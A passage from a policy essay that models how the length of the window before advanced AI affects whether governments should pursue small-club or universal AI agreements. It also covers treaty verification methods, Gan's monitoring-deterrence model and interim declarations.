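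The panel answered before METR published its report, and some of the panel's short-term forecasts already look slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One of Anthropic's models reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Forecasts also change faster than diplomats can negotiate. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* finds that forecasters generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. A government that chose between a club and universal talks based only on the latest forecast might have changed its mind twice in three years.

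### Why the window may not end on the forecast date

The length of the window depends on what an agreement is for. MIRI's draft is meant to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, so its window would close around when a superhuman AI researcher arrived. The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, allows much more development. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Governments could still adopt a plan like that after AI had started doing most AI research.

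The window could also close before AI reaches either milestone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a single discovery can suddenly make dangerous AI much cheaper to train. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress would. Another such discovery could, with little warning, leave inspectors watching the wrong data centers.

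Waiting also gives governments more to control, because once a company has trained a dangerous model, they have to control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones. That requires more intrusive monitoring. Lifland and colleagues add that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher if an American company developed one soon. An American company's head start might therefore give diplomats less time than it seems to.

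Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how time could run out even after two countries have agreed to pause. In Gan's model, one country is six months behind the other and might secretly resume development. A secret project started at the beginning of the pause would take 12 months to catch up, because the country that is behind usually learns a lot from the leader's advances and has less to copy as the gap closes. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project would go faster if it started later. One started two years into the pause would take only 5.7 months to catch up.

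Inspectors then have less time to discover cheating, so they have to monitor more intensively. In Gan's example, the minimum monitoring that deters the country that is behind is:

*m* = 0.383/*w*

Here *m* is the rate at which inspectors would detect a secret project, in detections per month, and *w* is the catch-up time in months. The number 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat. Each country gains only enough from the pause to cover the cost of monitoring at a rate of 0.0556. The required rate exceeds that limit when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never agree to a pause if monitoring cost twice as much.

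Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the monitoring in the example is rather weak. At the start of the pause, inspectors would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret project in time. A 50 percent chance would require a detection rate of 0.693/12, or about 0.058, slightly more than the countries would pay for. However, an agreement that also limited chip production would presumably last longer than the one in Gan's example.

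A deliberate slowdown could give negotiators more time. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown in their forecast, but they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. IFP, an American policy institute, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. An American pause without China might add six months by MIRI's estimate, or a year by Gan's. Either delay would help a negotiation that was nearly finished, but would be too short to help one that had barely started.

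### A simple model of the choice

The model below shows how the length of the window affects the choice between a club and universal talks. It is only an illustration, and all its inputs are invented. As before, the value of each option is its worth multiplied by its chance of being ready in time, but that chance now depends on the length of the window:

*value* = *worth* × (1 − exp(−*window*/*mean time*))

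The formula assumes that open talks are as likely to succeed in one month as in any other. Suppose a club that includes both leading powers takes 1.5 years on average to reach a deal, and universal talks take 6. Suppose also that a universal deal is worth 1, a club deal is worth half as much, and a deal that comes too late is worth nothing. In a two-year window, the club has a 74 percent chance of finishing, so its expected value is 0.37. Universal talks have a 28 percent chance, for an expected value of 0.28.

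| Option | 6 months | 2 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal talks | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Club with both leading powers | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same club, but no faster than universal talks | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Club without one leading power | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

With these inputs, the club is better than universal talks only if the window is shorter than about 3.7 years. If a superhuman AI researcher is built in 2027, the window for an agreement like MIRI's would probably be roughly six months to a year. The panel's forecasts suggest a much longer window.

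The third row of the table reflects the argument that conflicting interests set the pace. If a club also needs six years on average, it is as likely to finish as universal talks, but its deal is worth half as much. The club is then the worse choice however long the window is, so a short window alone is no reason to prefer it. Studies of trade talks suggest that small groups do have some advantage in speed, though estimates of that advantage vary.

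In the fourth row, one leading power is missing and the club deal is worth only 0.2. The club loses at every window too, even though it is four times as fast as universal talks. In a very short window, the chance of finishing is roughly proportional to speed, so a club that is four times as fast must be worth at least a quarter as much as a universal deal to do as well.

A club of like-minded states might be faster than that. If it needed only six months on average, it would beat universal talks in windows shorter than about 1.2 years. But its value could not rise above 0.2, however much time it had.

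In a six-month window, even the club with both leading powers fails 72 percent of the time. The real chance of failure is probably higher, because any serious negotiation takes some minimum time and the two powers may never agree. If there is only a one in five chance that they would ever accept limits, the values in the first two rows fall to a fifth, and the club's value in a six-month window is 0.03. That is still higher than the value of universal talks, but neither offers much protection.

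Uncertainty about the window also weakens the case for clubs. Suppose a government thinks there is a 75 percent chance the window is one year and a 25 percent chance it is ten. Weighting the results by those chances gives 0.31 for the club and 0.32 for universal talks. The government is fairly confident that time is short, but the club does no better, because universal talks gain so much if the window turns out to be long. This assumes the government must make one permanent choice. If it could start with a club and widen the talks later, the club would look better.

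### The time needed to build verification

The model so far leaves out the time governments need to prepare inspections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that inspectors could begin visiting data centers, counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if governments let them in, but that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research first. One of the more promising is a secure device that monitors what a chip is doing. Engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

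Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly find that the methods closest to ready are the ones that rely on people, which are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. These may fail if only a few loyal employees know about a violation. Methods that rely on chips, network devices or power sensors could reveal more, but a determined government could probably get around them until researchers solve some hard technical problems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

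AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that this wait is unnecessary because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Scher and Thiergart agree that access can often replace technology. But China objects most strongly to this kind of access, so governments may have to choose between intrusive checks now and less intrusive ones in a few years.

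More advanced technology may not remove that conflict. An essay in the national security publication War on the Rocks points out that better analysis makes cheating easier to detect but also lets inspectors learn more about a country's secrets. Both governments also need an institution to run the checks, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* finds that neither has one clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models.

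Suppose an agreement does no good until two years after governments sign it, because they have to build the verification system first. Both kinds of talks are then worthless in windows of up to two years, and the break-even point rises from 3.7 years to 5.7. In a three-year window, the club is worth 0.24 and universal talks are worth 0.15.

If governments start the technical work now, and it still takes two years, those values rise to 0.43 and 0.39. In this example, starting early adds more value than choosing the better kind of talks. Governments can also start before they agree on any limits. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technology.

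### Ways around the choice

Governments could run a club and universal talks at the same time. If neither slowed the other, and a universal deal replaced the club's once it was ready, the combined value would be 0.21 for a six-month window, 0.55 for two years and 0.91 for ten, higher in each case than either option alone. But if competition for the same officials made both sets of talks take twice as long, the values would fall to 0.11, 0.36 and 0.77, slightly below the better single option in each case. The talks would probably compete less if they dealt with different questions, such as training limits in the club and access to AI at the United Nations.

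Wilkinson and colleagues recount how the United Nations has worked on cybersecurity through two groups. By 2015, a small group of government experts had developed norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. A working group open to all UN members later reaffirmed those norms and, until 2025, discussed how to apply them. A permanent forum has now replaced both groups. The small group's text gained wider support, but this took about ten years, and the norms are voluntary.

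Preparing treaty texts in advance would save time too. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment, which added a group of refrigerant chemicals to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. The United States had led work on a complete draft years earlier, so governments could move fairly quickly once they wanted a deal. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend settling an agreement's scope, main duties and basic approach to compliance in advance, with separate modules that governments can adapt to different crises. MIRI's draft could serve as a starting point for an agreement to halt, although other states would presumably want changes to its two-member council.

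Preparation could help universal talks more than clubs, because large groups have more positions to reconcile. In the model, if prepared texts halved the average length of universal talks to three years and left the club's average unchanged, universal talks would be better however long the window was. If they halved both averages, the club would be better only in windows shorter than about 1.8 years. But drafting in advance is easy partly because negotiators can postpone disputes over enforcement and costs, which may still take years to settle.

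A crisis might make governments willing to reach an agreement, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that some crises help much more than others. The 2008 financial crisis hurt all the major economies at once, its causes were fairly clear, and central banks and finance ministries could already work together. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments argued about its origins and the World Health Organization had little power to coordinate them. An AI disaster that one country blamed on another's models might divide governments in the same way.

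Poorer economies outside the main negotiations suffered from the financial crisis but had little influence over the rules that followed. Involving such countries in drafting rules before an AI crisis could reduce that problem.

The leading powers could also announce a temporary limit on training runs and order their agencies to apply it while negotiators worked on the full text of a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) supports this order. It contrasts AI with the ozone layer, where the damage grew slowly enough for governments to begin with a convention that had no binding limits. Because AI develops much faster, the first stage of an agreement could include restrictions, and governments could decide when to relax them after seeing some evidence of how they were working.

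A declaration is worth less than a treaty because the next government can abandon it more easily. In a very short window, if leaders could agree on a declaration in half the time a treaty would take, the declaration would need to be worth at least half as much as the treaty to be the better choice. Leaders could make the declaration more credible by allowing the checks that need the least preparation, such as chip counts and staff interviews. They could add hardware monitoring to the treaty once engineers had built the equipment.
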